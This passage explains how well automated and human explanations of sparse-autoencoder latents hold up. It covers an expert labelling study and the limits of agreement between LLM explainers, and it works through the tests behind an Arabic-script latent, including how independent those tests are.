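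| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The explanations capture the pattern in the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
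| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The close agreement in the first two rows may not mean that nearly half of the latents are noise. The experts put only 88, 85 and 106 latents into these categories by hand. Classifiers sorted the rest, using the same measurements of each latent, including its automated scores. The system's default threshold for sending latents straight to the "needs revision" group was also meant to divide them roughly in half, so if the experts kept it, some of their agreement came from the software.

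To check the labels, one of the researchers, with help from a language model, re-labelled the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The experts' labels had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65 against this reference, averaged over the five categories, while the classifiers' labels for other latents in the set scored 0.23 to 0.29. The totals in the table are therefore rough estimates. The reference is also one person's judgement, so it may contain errors.

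The same comparison shows that automated scores can mislead. When Kim and colleagues sorted latents by default score thresholds, without an expert, 58 percent of the latents labelled noisy in the reference were classed as well-explained. The experts, using their classifiers, recognised 67 to 87 percent of the noisy latents.

Combining the three experts' labels raised the F1 score to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's own mix of manual and automatic labels. Most of this gain came from replacing automatic labels with another expert's manual ones. Summed over the three sessions, these replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting, which relies on agreement between experts, produced a net gain of 9. Only 33 latents had manual labels from more than one expert, so the study is a weak test of voting.

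### How much agreeing explainers add

Kim and colleagues added the scores as a second check because explainers that agree may share biases. The three explainers come from different companies, and the GPT and Gemini explanations, which Kim and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, were based on different inputs from Llama's. These differences make it less likely that a quirk of one model or one sample caused any agreement.

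All three still share other sources of error. The explainers describe the same latent from examples of where it is active, so they may all say it represents reasoning when it responds to the phrase "I need to", and scores on random texts seldom reveal the mistake. Llama also scores every explanation, including its own. Kim and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions make it less likely to favour its own, which seems reasonable, but Llama could still misunderstand a concept in the same way when explaining and when scoring. The nine scores for a latent are therefore far from independent.

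One pair of latents shows an error that more explainers could not have found. Latent 13143 was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and latent 13256 was active on "state". Each explanation fitted its own latent's examples. An expert saw that the first latent responded to every "sta" word shown except "state" only after comparing the two latents.

The explainers' consensus can also influence human judgments. One expert read the consensus before looking at the examples. For latent 10361, it was "missing". The expert found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. The consensus may have helped the expert notice a real pattern, or it may have led the expert to search until something fitted. Kim and colleagues treat this and two similar reversals as signs of anchoring, which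 the two experts who looked at the examples first did not show. They recommend that people interpret the examples themselves before seeing the consensus.

Disagreement between explainers is often more useful than agreement. If three explainers give incompatible descriptions, at least two are wrong or incomplete, and a person should inspect the latent. If they agree, they may still share an error. A researcher can make agreement more informative by giving the explainers texts from different corpora, including texts that don't activate the latent, or by having one explainer describe the latent's effect on the model's output without seeing what activates it.

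### The Arabic-script latent

Tests with different weaknesses can support an explanation much more strongly than tests that share the same ones. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper on SAEs for a one-layer language model, supports its explanation of an Arabic script latent with evidence of specificity, sensitivity, effect on the output and recurrence in a second model.

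| Test | Question | Error that a pass makes unlikely | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | When the latent is active, is the text in Arabic script? | The latent also responds to something else | The latent misses much Arabic script |
| Sensitivity | When the text is in Arabic script, is the latent active? | The latent has large gaps | The model does not use the latent |
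| Effect on the output | Does raising the latent make Arabic script more likely? | The latent has no influence on what the model predicts | The latent is an accident of one model |
| Recurrence | Does a second model have a latent that behaves the same way? | The latent is an accident of one training run | Both models picked up the same misleading pattern from their data |

Script is a good subject for the first two tests because a computer program can recognise Arabic letters by their character codes, without relying on a language model's judgement. These tests therefore need not share the errors of explainers and scorers. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is in Arabic script and that 80 percent of the tokens on which a latent is active are. Arabic script is then 800 times as common among the latent's active tokens as in the text overall. The other 20 percent of active tokens may be noise if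 their activations are all weak, but if some are strong, the latent probably has a second trigger.

A latent that responded only to one common Arabic word would be perfectly specific to Arabic but would miss almost all Arabic text without that word. The sensitivity test therefore has to include ordinary Arabic text, not just passages like the top examples.

Neither test shows that the model uses the latent. Text in Arabic script usually continues in Arabic script, so if the explanation is right, raising the latent should make Arabic characters more likely, and switching it off should make them less likely in Arabic text. This is easier to test in a one-layer model, because no later layers can transform the latent's contribution. In a deep model, the same latent might have a less direct effect.

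Recurrence in a second model is stronger evidence than recurrence in a second SAE for the same model, because a latent found in only one model could be an accident of that model's training. But recurrence doesn't rule out errors that come from what the two models have in common. If most of the Arabic script in their training text is in the Arabic language, a latent for the language could pass all four tests under the label "Arabic script".

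That possibility limits what the four tests can establish together. With a likelihood ratio of 3 each, independent passes would multiply the odds by 81. If 5 percent of wrong explanations confused script with language in this way and passed every test, that factor would fall to about 17, and more tests of the same kind could never raise it above 20. A few contrast cases would help distinguish script from language. Persian and Urdu use forms of the Arabic script, and people often write Arabic in Latin letters online. A latent for the script should be active on Persian and Urdu text and inactive on Arabic in Latin letters, while a latent for the language should do the reverse.
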